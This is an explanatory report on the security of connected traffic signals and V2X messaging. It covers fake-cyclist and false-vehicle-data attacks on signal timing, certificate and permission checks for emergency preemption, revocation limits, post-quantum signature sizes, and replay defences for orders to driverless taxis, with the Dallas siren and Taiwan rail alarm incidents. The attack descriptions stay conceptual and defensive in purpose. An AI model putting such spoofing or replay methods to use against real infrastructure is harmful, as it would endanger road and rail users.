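Some Dutch traffic signals shorten the wait for a green light when a phone app reports that a cyclist is approaching. In 2020, Wesley Neelen and Rik van Duijn, founders of the security company Zolder, simulated a continuous stream of cyclists, Computable reported.

In Zolder's *Hacking the traffic light of the future*, Neelen and van Duijn describe testing two apps at real junctions. One of the apps worked with signals in ten municipalities. When other traffic was present, the fake cyclists got a green light sooner. At an empty junction, the second app turned the signal green immediately. An attacker could do this from anywhere with an internet connection and at many junctions at once, making drivers wait for cyclists who did not exist. Neelen and van Duijn called the impact "annoying", though people involved in the projects told them that annoyed road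 users are dangerous. Neelen and van Duijn had not found a way to give cars a green light, and they warned that imitating emergency vehicles would be much more serious.

These apps had both weaknesses. The second app required no authentication, and neither system could really tell one cyclist from another, so one phone could pose as many cyclists. The message standard behind the first app supports signatures, but the developers had not used the standard's protections, or had used them incorrectly. Zolder reported the findings to both developers and argued for designing such systems with security in mind from the start. Signatures could reveal that a hundred apparent cyclists were one phone, but they could not prove that the phone's owner was on a bicycle or near the junction. Neelen and van Duijn accepted this, writing that "we do have to trust input from road participants".

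In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (2018), Chen, Yin and colleagues at the University of Michigan studied an attack that did not involve forging the sender's identity. They assumed that certificates worked perfectly and that every message came from the vehicle that had signed it. Their attacker controlled one vehicle's equipment and could lie only about things such as its speed and position. The target, a signal system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation, collects reports from approaching vehicles and works out the timing that should cause the least total delay. It had cut delay by 26.6 per cent in trials at real junctions in Arizona and California.

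In simulations, a single vehicle sending false data raised total delay by as much as 68.1 per cent. Suppose that vehicles at a junction lose 100 hours to delay without the system. The system reduces this to 73.4 hours, and the attack then raises it to 73.4 × 1.681, or about 123.4 hours, which is 23.4 per cent more than without the system.

Chen and colleagues found that one car among a hundred or more could do this because of a compromise in the design. The roadside computer had only a few seconds to make each plan and was too weak to look far ahead, which gave the last vehicle to arrive far too much influence over the result. A faster computer would help but would not be enough until about 95 per cent of vehicles send reports. The researchers cited a forecast that this would take 25 to 30 years. Until then, the system has to estimate where the other vehicles are from those that do report,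 including the one sending false data.

To test how the attack could affect traffic, the researchers filmed a real junction for an hour, counted the vehicles by hand and used the counts to simulate the attack at that junction. In the simulation, queues in the turning lanes spilled over and blocked whole approaches. During the jam, 22 per cent of vehicles needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute.

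Chen and colleagues suggested three defences: algorithms that cope better with the long transition, more powerful roadside computers, and comparing vehicles' reports with sensors that the road authority controls. Shen, Wan and colleagues, who include some of the same team, later pursued the last idea in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, which combines roadside sensors with rules that real traffic always obeys. Checking reports against sensors seems the most promising of the three defences, since it is the only one that tests whether a report is true. A similar check would help the fire dispatcher, since a camera or a second emergency call could confirm which block is burning.

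A false message can come from an honest sender. *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (Jiménez, Arquero-Gallego and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of false satellite positioning signals on real V2X equipment, which vehicles and roadside equipment use to exchange messages with each other and with other road users. A vehicle deceived by such signals calculates a false position and reports it under a valid certificate. Revoking that certificate would punish an owner who has done nothing wrong.

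Signals that learn their own timing depend even more on such reports. In *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs*, Stern and Kiani (2026) simulated four junctions in Hennepin County, Minnesota, using the county's real traffic patterns. They trained a controller for each junction by reinforcement learning, in which software tries different timings and receives a reward when vehicles wait less. They then added nonexistent vehicles to the counts at all four junctions, at five levels of severity, and ran each level ten times.

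With accurate counts, the learning controllers kept fewer vehicles waiting than a fixed timetable did. As the false counts grew, the learning controllers performed worse, while the fixed timetable was unaffected because it uses no counts. At peak hours there was more traffic than any controller could handle, so the off-peak comparison is clearer. Stern and Kiani present the results as graphs and give no percentage for the loss, so nobody can compare it with the Michigan figure. The false counts were also random, whereas the Michigan attacker chose false data to do the most damage. The Minnesota results therefore show more clearly that these controllers depend on accurate counts than how much harm a skilled attacker could do.

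Fixed-time signals are immune to false vehicle counts, but not to someone changing their timings, which the Michigan road agency's controllers let anyone on the network do. Stern therefore overstates their security by calling them "bulletproof when it comes to cybersecurity" in University of Minnesota CTS's *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals*.

The Minnesota report's abstract says that it presents ways to overcome the weakness through "federation". Stern explains that neighbouring junctions would share their counts, so that a count that did not fit with the others would stand out. This is a sensible proposal, but it still needs a test, as University of Minnesota CTS notes that it was not part of the simulation. The researchers did simulate a change to the rewards, in which each controller took account of its immediate neighbours instead of the whole network. This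 trained the controllers better and reduced the number of stopped vehicles, but it does not check whether a count is true.

### What limits the damage

The live tests show what an outsider can make a signal do, but the figures for how much this would disrupt traffic come only from simulations.

| Study | What nobody checked | Where the researchers tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peppels, reported by DutchNews.nl | Who sent the radio request | A traffic light, changed remotely | Red light turned green |
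| Ghena and colleagues | Who was giving the controller instructions | One live junction | Lights changed on command |
| Zolder | Who sent the report, and whether the cyclist existed | Live signals for cyclists | Earlier or immediate green |
| Gao and Liu | Who sent some commands, and whether some settings were safe | Original software on test machines | Missing yellow, shorter pedestrian time, unauthorised shutdown |
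| Chen and colleagues | Whether a vehicle's report was true | Simulation of a real junction | Delay up by as much as 68.1 per cent |
| Stern and Kiani | Whether vehicle counts were true | Simulation of four junctions | More stopped vehicles, with no percentage given |

None of these studies reports a crash. A separate device in the cabinet, which American engineers call a malfunction management unit, is one reason to expect fewer crashes than the attacks might suggest. It sits between the controller and the lights and holds a list of the lights that may be lit together. The list is wired into a circuit board, so an intruder who takes over the controller's software can't edit it. If the controller signals green to two crossing streams of traffic, or cuts a yellow too short, the unit overrides it and switches the junction to a safe pattern, such as flashing red. The Dutch signals had a similar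 safeguard, and Zolder could not make two conflicting lights turn green together.

The device checks only whether a command's result would be safe, not who sent it, so it stops a forged command, a replayed one and an engineer's mistake equally well. It was designed to catch faults, and its protection against attackers is a by-product. Ghena and colleagues say that any similar safeguard needs a reliable way to detect an unsafe command, the power to force the machine into a safe state, and complete isolation from the software it guards against. The need for isolation is easy to miss. One of the systems that Gao and Liu tested used a second program to monitor the main one. When the second program stopped running, the main one kept its light green and continued to report that all was well.

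Many harmful orders are safe by this standard. Showing red in every direction creates no conflict, and neither do greens that are too short to clear the queue. A forged request from a fake ambulance also passes, because the controller carries it out with proper yellows. The unit prevents collisions between streams of traffic that obey the lights, but it doesn't prevent congestion.

A junction that has dropped into flashing mode, its safe state, stays there until a technician resets it, so an attacker who can trigger the safeguard remotely could disable junctions faster than the agency can send people out. Waymo's remote staff would be just as overstretched if a forged order stopped its fleet. This kind of safeguard is also harder to build for taxis. A circuit board can store the safe combinations of lights at a junction, but whether a taxi can stop safely depends on where it is and what is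 behind it.

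## Proving the sender's role: certificates in vehicle communication

Older traffic signals turn green for any transmitter that produces the right pattern of light or radio message. In newer V2X systems, an ambulance signs its request and attaches a certificate that specifies which requests its equipment may send. The rules for signing and checking come from IEEE 1609.2, a standard for securing messages between vehicles and roadside equipment.

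*Connected Vehicle Roadside Equipment --> ITS Roadway Equipment*, a page from a reference architecture for connected vehicles, rates the need for integrity in preemption requests as high. If unauthorised vehicles could send these requests, they could stop traffic across a city. The need for availability is only moderate, since a crew whose request fails can still use its siren. A fire crew facing a driverless taxi has a weaker fallback in hand signals, which failed in Austin.

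### How a traffic signal checks an ambulance's request

An ambulance requests a green light by sending a message from its on-board unit to a roadside unit connected to the traffic signal's controller. *Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication* (Abrar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) explains that under IEEE 1609.2, the sender of a signed message adds the time and place at which it generated the message, its signature, and either its full certificate or an eight-byte digest calculated from the certificate. A receiver that already holds the certificate can look it up from the digest. The certificate contains the sender's public key, its permissions, the region and period in which it is valid, and the signature of the authority that issued it.

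The roadside unit uses the public key to check the message's signature. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) explains that the sender signs a value calculated from both the message and the certificate. If the signature covered only the message, someone could obtain their own certificate for the ambulance's public key and attach it to a message the ambulance had signed.

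Anyone can write a certificate and sign messages with the matching key, so the roadside unit also has to check who issued the certificate. In the US system, an issuing authority signs the ambulance's certificate, an intermediate authority signs the issuing authority's certificate, and a root authority signs the intermediate authority's certificate. Technicians load the root's certificate into the roadside unit in a secure setting before the unit goes into service. The unit can then verify each signature in the chain until it reaches an authority it already trusts.

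*Security Credential Management System Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2016), a specification for US pilot projects from the carmakers' consortium CAMP, also requires the receiver to check that neither the sender's certificate nor that of any authority in the chain has been revoked. The receiver then rejects the certificate if it has expired or if the sender is outside the region it covers, as when the ambulance is in Nevada but its certificate is valid only in Utah.

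An ordinary car behind the ambulance could pass all of these checks, since it also has a genuine unit and a current certificate. But each certificate lists the applications for which its holder may sign messages, using numbers called provider service identifiers. If the car's certificate lists only the identifier for basic safety messages, which report a vehicle's position and speed, the roadside unit rejects a signal request from the car.

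A city bus may also send signal requests, but usually to extend a green light by a few seconds rather than to interrupt the whole cycle. A second field, called service-specific permissions, distinguishes the bus from the ambulance. According to SAE International's *Service Specific Permissions and Security Guidelines for Connected Vehicle Applications* (2020), it records which activities the holder may carry out within an application. The table shows how the checks would treat three genuine units.

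| Check | Ambulance | City bus | Private car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature matches the message and certificate | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Chain leads to a trusted root, with nothing revoked | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Certificate is valid now and here | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Application identifier covers signal requests | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Specific permissions include emergency preemption | Pass | Fail | Fail |

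The last row depends on someone having defined the specific permissions. *Provider Service Identifiers (PSID) and Service Specific Permissions (SSP) Technical Primer* (Schneeberger, Anderson and O'Hara, 2019) recommends them for applications that give some devices special privileges, but an application can exist without them. In that case, any unit allowed to send signal requests could describe itself as an ambulance in the text of its message, and its certificate would not show whether that was true.

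A city could build a dispatcher's certificate in the same way, with an identifier for orders to fleets and specific permissions that distinguish closing a block from stopping every vehicle. The certificate would also need an entry for the largest area an order may close, because the existing region field limits only where the certificate is valid.

### Who vouches for the ambulance

The assurance begins with enrolment. In the US design, a certification service decides which models of device are eligible, and another component attests that a particular unit belongs to an eligible model. An enrolment authority then issues the unit a long-term certificate, which Brecht and colleagues compare to a passport. The unit uses this certificate only to request the ones it will use on the road.

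The SCMS Manager sets policy for the US system and allows only compliant devices to receive certificates, according to *US SCMS Manager Policy*, a summary from ISO/TC 204, the international standards committee for transport systems. When a unit requests certificates, it lists its assigned identifiers and permissions, and the issuing authority validates them, as ISO/TC 204 explains elsewhere.

However, this validation relies on permissions assigned earlier. It can confirm that the unit's records allow preemption, but not that the unit is inside an ambulance. Schneeberger and colleagues advise settling permissions with the device vendor and the credential provider before the application is final. In practice, assurance of the sender's role probably depends on the agency that orders the equipment and the firm that configures it, and both need to be told about changes. If an ambulance service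 sells an old vehicle with the unit still inside, the buyer's requests will pass every check in the table until somebody reports the sale.

Mistakes are expensive to correct. If a unit enrols with the wrong permissions, technicians may have to take it out of the vehicle and set it up again at a depot, or bring a roadside unit down from its pole.

Public agencies also have to agree on which roles should get the permission. FireRescue1's *Va. city rolls out green-light technology for fire trucks, not ambulances* (2026) reported that ambulance officials in one Virginia city wanted the priority that its fire trucks were getting. The city could not enforce its policy with certificates that carry a single permission for all emergency vehicles. It would need separate permissions for fire trucks and ambulances, and visiting vehicles from other counties would have to use the same set of permissions.

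The three federal pilot projects, in New York City, Tampa and Wyoming, had no standard guidance on permissions for signal requests, so they wrote their own with their vendors. They also planned specific permissions for basic safety messages but dropped them after others in the field raised concerns about defining a vehicle's permissions at enrolment. Years later, in November 2025, SAE International's *Minimum Requirements to Support Traffic Signal Priority and Preemption* (2025) specified a method for making signal requests that is meant to work nationwide.

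### The US and European credential systems

A car with V2X equipment broadcasts its position up to ten times a second. If it signed every message with the same certificate, anyone with enough receivers could follow it around a city. The US Security Credential Management System (SCMS) therefore gives each car at least 20 pseudonym certificates a week. These contain no real-world identifier, and the car switches between them, for example every five minutes. At 20 certificates a week each, 300 million vehicles would need about 300 billion a year. The largest existing system Brecht and colleagues knew of, run for payment cards, issued fewer than ten billion.

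An earlier trial used a separate certificate for every five minutes of the year, or 105,120 a year. A three-year supply would have required a car to store more than 300,000. Over 95 per cent would have expired unused, because the average American commutes for less than an hour a day. The weekly batches, adapted from a European carmakers' consortium, need far less storage. But because all 20 certificates in a batch are valid at once, one compromised unit can be used to impersonate 20 vehicles, much as one phone was used to imitate a stream of cyclists at Dutch signals.

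The US design divides the work between organisations to prevent insiders from tracking cars. A registration authority knows which car requested certificates but cannot read them, because the issuing authority encrypts them for the car. The issuing authority does not know which car will receive them. At least two organisations would have to collude to learn anything useful about a car's movements.

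An ambulance with its siren on has little need for this secrecy. The design includes identification certificates for vehicles that need to identify themselves, for instance to enter a closed road, and an ambulance asking for a green light would probably use one. A dispatcher does not need anonymity either, so a system for fleet orders could adopt the chain of certificates and the permissions without the pseudonyms, which account for most of the design's complexity.

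Europe's system has a similar division. An enrolment authority gives each unit a long-term credential, and an authorisation authority issues short-lived certificates for signing messages. ISO/TC 204 lists these certificates as authorisation tickets. *Securing Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Communication Platforms* (2020) describes a vehicle receiving one certificate for each service it requests, so the European certificates also separate roles.

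These certificates take up much of any message that includes them. Under IEEE 1609.2, a basic safety message contains 39 bytes of information about the vehicle. With a 64-byte signature, a 170-byte certificate and a header, it grows to 301 bytes. To save space, US vehicles include the full certificate in only every fifth message and send its digest in the others.

Checking signatures is also a lot of work. If 100 vehicles within range each send ten messages a second, a receiver that verifies all of them has one millisecond for each signature. Missing certificates cause longer delays. In Europe, a vehicle that receives an unknown certificate digest has to ask nearby vehicles for the certificate, which takes at least several hundred milliseconds, according to *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022). An ambulance travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers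 five metres in 300 milliseconds. That delay could matter for a collision warning, but much less for a request to a traffic signal that needs several seconds to change.

### Detecting misbehaviour and revoking certificates

A certificate shows what its holder may send, but the message can still be false, as the Michigan researchers' simulated car showed. V2X systems try to catch senders of false messages afterwards. Brecht and colleagues give the example of a car that reports its position three metres to one side of its true position, which sets off collision warnings in oncoming cars. Those cars store the suspicious messages and send them, encrypted, to a misbehaviour authority. After enough reports, the authority investigates, and it can ask the other organisations whether several pseudonym certificates belong to the same unit.

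To revoke a unit, the authority adds it to a list that receivers download. The authority publishes two previously secret numbers from which any receiver can recognise all of that car's certificates from the current week onwards. Listing each certificate separately would make the list enormous, since a car may hold three years' supply, or about 3,100 certificates. Receivers cannot use the two numbers to recognise certificates from earlier weeks, so the driver's earlier journeys are not exposed.

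How well this works depends on how reliably cars and the authority can recognise false messages. Much of the research uses VeReMi, a public dataset of simulated traffic in which every message is labelled genuine or false. According to *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026), VeReMi covers five ways of falsifying a position, and a successor, VeReMi NextGen, covers 15 attacks on the European equivalent of basic safety messages, in cities and on motorways. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) tests a reinforcement-learning detector on VeReMi. In these tests, attackers report a fixed position, a position at a constant offset from the true one, random positions or random speeds, or they send accurate messages late.

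Error rates from such data need careful reading. A car that jumps to random positions is much easier to detect than one that sends plausible false data, as the car in the Michigan study did. In VeReMi NextGen, the researchers also insert the attacks into prerecorded messages, so the surrounding traffic never reacts to them. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* addresses this by recording how vehicles respond.

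Even a very low rate of false alarms would overwhelm a national system. A car that drives for an hour a day sends up to 36,000 messages. If 300 million cars did so and a detector wrongly flagged one message in a million, it would produce up to 10.8 million false reports a day. The authority therefore cannot revoke a unit based on a single report and needs repeated evidence from several receivers.

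That makes misbehaviour detection a poor fit for override commands. A car that broadcasts a false position sends ten messages a second for the detector to examine, but a false order to close a block may be a single message. The taxis will have obeyed it before anyone has collected enough reports to revoke the sender's certificate.

### Stolen units, late lists and unfamiliar issuers

The design assumes that secure hardware protects the private keys. The hardware makes it hard to copy a key out of an ambulance's unit, but a thief who takes the whole unit can use the key without copying it. The stolen unit's requests will have valid signatures and the right permissions. They may also look normal to a misbehaviour detector, since ambulances are supposed to ask for green lights. The ambulance service would probably be the first to raise the alarm, when it notices that the unit is missing.

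After the authority revokes the unit, receivers still have to learn of it. CAMP told pilot participants to download the latest revocation list as often as possible and at least once a week. A roadside unit that fetched its list just before the revocation could therefore accept the stolen unit for almost seven more days. The pilots' live system also started without an authority to receive misbehaviour reports, because CAMP had left reporting to a later release.

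The lists may be incomplete too. Brecht and colleagues assumed that each vehicle could store at least 10,000 entries, a file of about 400 kilobytes. For 300 million vehicles, that is one entry per 30,000 vehicles. If the authority revokes more units than a receiver can store, the receiver keeps the entries most relevant to it, based for example on location or severity, and continues to trust the other revoked units.

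Ambulances may fall under different rules. In one passage, Brecht and colleagues say that identification certificates never go on the broadcast list and that the system refuses to renew them. Elsewhere, they assign these certificates to a separate series of lists. The two passages are consistent if only roadside units, which have more storage, download that series. But if a city relies only on refusing renewals, a stolen ambulance unit will work until its current certificates expire.

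Equipment without a connection makes the problem worse. The US design loads cars with one to three years of certificates so that they can keep working offline, but this also gives a thief a long supply. Brecht and colleagues propose that vehicles pass revocation lists to each other on the road so that the lists reach offline cars. They cite a simulation in which one roadside unit could supply the whole Zurich area within a few hours.

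They also point out that the system would not need lists if units had to fetch new certificates frequently, because the authority could refuse to renew them. They rejected this for private cars, which may connect too rarely. Frequent renewal seems better suited to dispatch centres, which normally have a good connection. If a dispatcher's certificate lasted one day, a thief could use it for a day at most. However, if a storm cut a centre off from the issuing authority, the centre would lose its power to close streets within a day, perhaps while the emergency continued.

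Jurisdictions can trust each other's certificates only if they agree on the root and on what the permissions mean. *Comparison of Credential Management Systems* (2026) describes how the US, European and Chinese systems are converging on the certificate format from IEEE 1609.2. A shared format lets a receiver read a foreign certificate, but the receiver should accept the certificate only if it trusts the foreign root. Within one country, a common root solves most of this problem. A taxi could authenticate a dispatcher from the next county, although the dispatcher's certificate would still need to permit orders outside that county.

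A common root is also a single point of failure. The US design protects it with electors, independent bodies that vote to approve or remove a root authority. Units accept the change if enough electors have signed it, so nobody has to recall millions of vehicles. With three electors, the system can survive the compromise of one. The design also limits the damage from a compromised issuer of revocation lists, which can falsely revoke only the units under its own jurisdiction. That limit would matter for override commands, because an attacker who could revoke every dispatcher's certificate could cause harm without forging any orders.

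These limits all look more serious when vehicles are driverless than they did to the system's designers. The risk assessment behind the US design considered only applications that warn drivers. According to the assessment, hacking the credential system posed no direct risk to life, because a false message could not steer or brake a car. The main concern was that drivers would switch the equipment off after too many false warnings. A driverless taxi that moves or stops on command has no driver to judge whether the message is right, so anyone who reuses the design for such commands needs a new risk assessment.

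### Signatures that resist quantum computers

A sufficiently large quantum computer could break ECDSA, the signature method that IEEE 1609.2 requires, and allow an attacker to forge any certificate in the chain. No such computer exists yet, but Abrar and colleagues note that new vehicles will stay on the road for nearly 15 years and roadside units for up to 20. The US National Security Agency aims to finish moving national security systems to quantum-resistant methods by 2035.

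The replacements are much larger, and V2X radio has little room for them. Abrar and colleagues calculated the size of a basic safety message with its certificate under the US radio profile, which allows at most 2,481 bytes in one transmission:

| Signature method | Signature (bytes) | Message with certificate (bytes) | Fits in one transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256, the current method | 64 | 301 | Yes |
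| Falcon-512 | 666 | 1,735 | Yes |
| Dilithium-2 | 2,420 | 3,904 | No |
| SPHINCS+-SHA2-128s | 7,856 | 8,060 | No |

Even when the sender replaces the certificate with the digest, a Dilithium-2 message is 2,495 bytes long, 14 bytes over the limit. That left Falcon-512, which the researchers compared with ECDSA in 24 simulated scenarios at a four-way junction. They required at least 90 per cent of messages to reach a roadside unit. With 10 vehicles per kilometre and a clear line of sight, both methods met this standard. With 20 vehicles per kilometre, ECDSA delivered 95.4 per cent and Falcon-512 only 79.9 per cent, because larger messages take up more of the channel and collide more often. When buildings blocked the line of sight, neither method reached 90 per cent at any distance. A better-placed antenna would therefore help an ambulance approaching from behind a corner more than a different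 signature would.

Messages that arrived took about 52 milliseconds on average with either method. Abrar and colleagues conclude that Falcon-512's extra computation adds almost no delay, but their measurement cannot support this because it ended before the receiver checked the signature. An earlier benchmark they cite offers better support, since in it an automotive processor verified Falcon signatures fast enough for V2X.

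The simulator also left out two parts of the radio profile. One reduces repeated collisions and might have improved the results. The other would have made Falcon-512 messages with certificates take up the whole channel, and would probably have worsened the results. The delivery rates are therefore useful for comparing the two methods but not for predicting delivery on a real street.

Basic safety messages are the hardest case because every vehicle sends them constantly. An ambulance rarely sends a request, and it can repeat one that fails to arrive. If each attempt had an independent 79.9 per cent chance of arriving, three attempts would all fail only 0.8 per cent of the time. The true failure rate would be higher, because vehicles reserve the same slot for several transmissions, so messages that collide once can collide again. An order sent from an operator to its taxis over an ordinary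 mobile data connection avoids the 2,481-byte limit, so fleets could adopt resistant signatures on that link sooner than V2X systems can.

Other researchers are trying to shrink the messages. *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* (2026) reduces a European vehicle message from 6,516 bytes (using the standardised version of Dilithium-2) to 1,644 bytes, which would fit in one transmission but is still more than five times the size of the current US message. *Pseudonym Scheme Based on Hybrid Certificates for Security Credential Management System* (2026) applies Falcon-512 to units' requests for new certificates. These requests also grow, but they do not have to fit into a short radio broadcast. Abrar and colleagues found no commercial vehicle or roadside unit whose production software supports any of the quantum-resistant methods.

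### Use in 2026

In the United States, signed preemption requests have been demonstrated publicly as a step towards wider use. USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* describes a $60 million federal programme with sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah. In July and August 2026, the Texas and Utah teams demonstrated their systems, including preemption for emergency vehicles, to qualify for the next phase of funding. Both carmakers' own vehicles and cars with add-on units took part. Arizona's demonstration was due later that year.

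The national plan is far more ambitious. It aims to equip a quarter of signalized intersections in the 75 largest metropolitan areas by 2028, according to RCR Wireless News' *DoT releases national V2X plan*. Between 2032 and 2036, it aims to reach three-quarters of all intersections nationwide, according to USDOT. The country has about 300,000 state and local signals, so the later target would mean equipping about 225,000 intersections.

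Carmakers have been reluctant to rely on what those junctions broadcast. Utah DOT's *Enabling Trust and Deployment Through Verified Connected Intersections* (2025) reports that lack of trust in the data was one of three barriers to putting V2X in production cars. The project planned to test junctions and record passes in their certificates, so that cars could distinguish tested junctions from those that only had permission to broadcast. The project's tools found errors, which the team worked to correct, but the project did not complete its planned corridor of fully validated junctions. The team attributed the remaining obstacles to factors outside its control.

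Under this idea, the certificate would prove the sender's role and also show that somebody had checked the quality of the sender's information. A dispatch centre could earn similar certification by showing that its software turns addresses into the right areas on a map. But the certification would only show that the software worked on the day of the test.

None of these accounts describes a driverless fleet acting on signed V2X commands, although an operator could be using them without announcing it. In 2026, USDOT was still offering up to $5 million for proposals to build prototypes that combine connectivity and automation in carmakers' vehicles. In Austin, Seattle and California, orders or information about emergencies go to the operator instead. The operator's computers could apply the same checks to a signed closure order, which would be faster than having staff judge an email. But an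 operator in California probably could not insist on a signature, because the law lets officials use any commonly available means of communication.

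## Rejecting repeated and outdated commands, and replacing old channels

A valid signature and the right permissions do not rule out a replay. To detect one, the receiver needs a reliable clock, a record of earlier commands, or a way to reply to the sender.

### How receivers detect a replay

A timestamp lets the taxi refuse commands older than a set age, but only if the taxi's clock is right. A clock running ten minutes slow makes a ten-minute-old copy look new, while one running ten minutes fast makes every genuine order look stale. If the clock is set by satellite signals, false signals like those that gave V2X equipment the wrong position can also make it wrong. Even with a perfect clock, the taxi will accept a copy sent soon enough after the original.

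An expiry time also needs a clock, though an error of a few seconds rarely matters. It ends a closure even if the taxi never hears from the dispatcher again. But it does not block copies of the command that arrive before it passes, and the dispatcher has to guess how long the fire will last.

A counter does not need a clock. The dispatcher numbers each order, and the taxi stores the highest number it has accepted and refuses any order whose number is not higher. This takes very little memory, but the two sides' counts can easily stop matching. If the dispatch centre replaces its computer and starts again from one, the taxis will reject every genuine order until someone corrects the count. If order 58 arrives before order 57 on a busy network, the taxis will refuse order 57. And a taxi that never received order 57 will accept a recording of it hours later if no higher-numbered order has arrived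 by then.

Single-use identifiers don't require orders to arrive in sequence. Each order carries a random number that the dispatcher never uses again, and the taxi keeps a list of the numbers it has handled and rejects any repeats. The taxi would have to keep this list forever, so designers usually add a timestamp to each order and have the taxi delete identifiers once their orders are too old to pass the time check. The method fails if a restart erases the list. It also fails if an operator receives orders on two servers that do not share a list, because each server will accept the same order once.

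In challenge and response, the taxi sends the dispatcher a new random number, and the dispatcher signs it together with the order. A recording of an old order fails because it contains the wrong number. The taxi doesn't need a clock or a long record of past orders, but the link back to the dispatcher may be too slow on an overloaded network. The random numbers must be unpredictable and never repeat, or an old answer might fit a new challenge. With 1,000 taxis, the dispatcher must sign 1,000 separate answers. Challenge and response therefore suits the link between a dispatcher and an operator, where one exchange is enough for the whole fleet.

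### A worked example

Suppose that at 14:00:00 the fire dispatcher signs an order closing a block until 15:00:00. The order includes a single-use identifier. Taxis accept an order for 30 seconds after the dispatcher signs it, and their clocks may differ from the dispatcher's by up to 2 seconds. These values are illustrative.

Each taxi accepts this order until its own clock reads 14:00:32, so that clock error doesn't make it refuse a genuine order. A taxi whose clock is 2 seconds slow will show that time when the dispatcher's clock reads 14:00:34, so a copy can pass the time check for at most 34 seconds. Each taxi must also accept orders stamped up to 2 seconds ahead of its own clock, because a taxi with a slow clock would otherwise reject an order that arrived immediately.

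| Dispatcher's clock | What reaches the taxi | Time check | Identifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:01 | The original order | Pass | New | The taxi avoids the block until 15:00:00 |
| 14:00:20 | A copy | Pass | Already on the list | Rejected |
| 14:05:00 | A copy | Fail | No need to check | Rejected |
| 14:08:00 | A newly signed list of current orders, for a taxi that was offline | Pass | New | The taxi avoids the block until 15:00:00 |

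The copy at 14:00:20 has a valid signature, the right permissions, a recent timestamp and an end time well in the future. The taxi can recognize it as a repeat only because it remembers the identifier. A counter could also work, since it also records what has arrived. Until its clock passes 14:00:32, the taxi has to keep the identifier in storage that survives a restart.

Repeating a closure order after 20 seconds is harmless unless the dispatcher has already withdrawn the closure, but repeating an order to move forward ten metres would make the taxi move twice.

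The copy at 14:05 is five minutes old, so it fails the time check even with a 2-second clock error. Even a taxi that has lost its list of identifiers will reject it. The block stays closed after the copy is rejected because the original order is still in force.

An order therefore needs two time limits. The 30-second limit for accepting it depends on how long messages take to arrive, while the 60-minute limit for obeying it depends on the fire. If the software used 30 seconds for both, taxis would start driving back towards the fire half a minute after the order. If it used 60 minutes for both, a copy of the order would pass the time check until 15:00, and each taxi would need to remember every identifier for an hour.

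A taxi that was in an underground car park from 13:58 to 14:08 missed the original order, and under the strict limit it would reject the same message if sent again, because the message is now eight minutes old. Relaxing the time check for taxis that have been offline would also let anyone with a recording of an old order replay it to them. Instead, the taxi should fetch the current orders from its operator as soon as it reconnects.

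The taxi has a return link at that point, so it can send a random number with its request, and the operator can sign that number together with the list. This prevents anyone from passing off yesterday's list as today's. The operator should sign the list as a whole, because the taxi could not detect a missing order if each were signed separately. A current list also shows any withdrawals the taxi missed.

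When the order goes through an operator, each link needs its own limit on how old a message it will accept. If the taxis measured their 30 seconds from the dispatcher's signature, an operator that used the full two minutes California allows would deliver the order about 90 seconds too late. The operator should check the dispatcher's timestamp when the order arrives, then sign its own instruction with the current time and keep the original end time of 15:00.

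### The Dallas sirens

Repeated messages set off all 156 of Dallas's outdoor warning sirens at 11:42 p.m. on 7 April 2017, although officials never said publicly that the messages were recordings. Staff tried various ways of silencing the sirens and had shut down the whole system by 1:17 a.m., 95 minutes later, according to the City of Dallas's *Update on Dallas sirens* (2017).

City of Dallas' *Addendum Item # 4* (2017), a paper for the city council, explains why silencing the sirens took so long. The intruder kept sending activation messages, so the city could stop the sirens only by disconnecting the system. That left it unable to send a real warning. WFAA (2017) reported that forecasters expected severe storms the following Monday, by which time the city said the system was working again.

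Officials at first blamed a malfunction, then said someone had hacked the system, probably from the Dallas area. City manager T.C. Broadnax called it "a radio issue" and declined to describe the method in case someone tried it again, according to the Dallas Observer's *Dallas Siren Hack Came Via Radio Frequency, Not Computer, City Says*. A city spokesperson confirmed to WFAA that staff had not set the system to encrypt its signal. According to the council paper, the intruder had exploited a security vulnerability, which the paper did not identify.

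Bishop (2017), writing from outside the city government in *a Dallas accident*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, guessed that the intruder might have replayed a test transmission or broken in at a control point. Sirens that kept a record of message identifiers would have ignored replayed messages, but if the intruder could write new ones, the sirens would have needed a way to check the sender.

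The city responded by adding "extra encryption and other security measures", according to City of Dallas' *City Manager update on outdoor warning siren system* (2017). Encryption hides a message's contents but does not by itself stop a replay, because a receiver decrypts a copy as easily as the original. The other measures may have included a freshness check, but the city did not describe them. The council paper included a request for up to $100,000 for the work.

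### Taiwan's high-speed line

A freshness check does not stop an attacker who can create new messages under a genuine identity. This appears to have happened on Taiwan's high-speed railway at 11:23 p.m. on 5 April 2026, when a general alarm arrived over the staff radio network. The control centre's system automatically passed it to nearby trains, whose drivers then braked by hand, according to 吳 (2026), in *高鐵通訊系統遭入侵釀列車急煞 檢方起訴男大生求刑2年*. In October, prosecutors charged a university student with sending the alarm, said his only motive was curiosity about radio, and asked for a two-year sentence.

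Reports differ on whether the alarm stopped three trains or four. Focus Taiwan's *Student indicted over false alarm that halted high-speed rail trains* (2026) gives four, three carrying passengers and one running empty. The widely reported figure of 48 minutes is the trains' combined delay, according to 吳, although Domino Theory reported that the trains halted for that long. Individual trains were delayed by 12 to 20 minutes, according to 李 (2026), in *高鐵無線電遭盜接 鐵道局揪3缺失*, and Taipei Times (2026) reported that operations resumed at 11:43 p.m., 20 minutes after the alarm.

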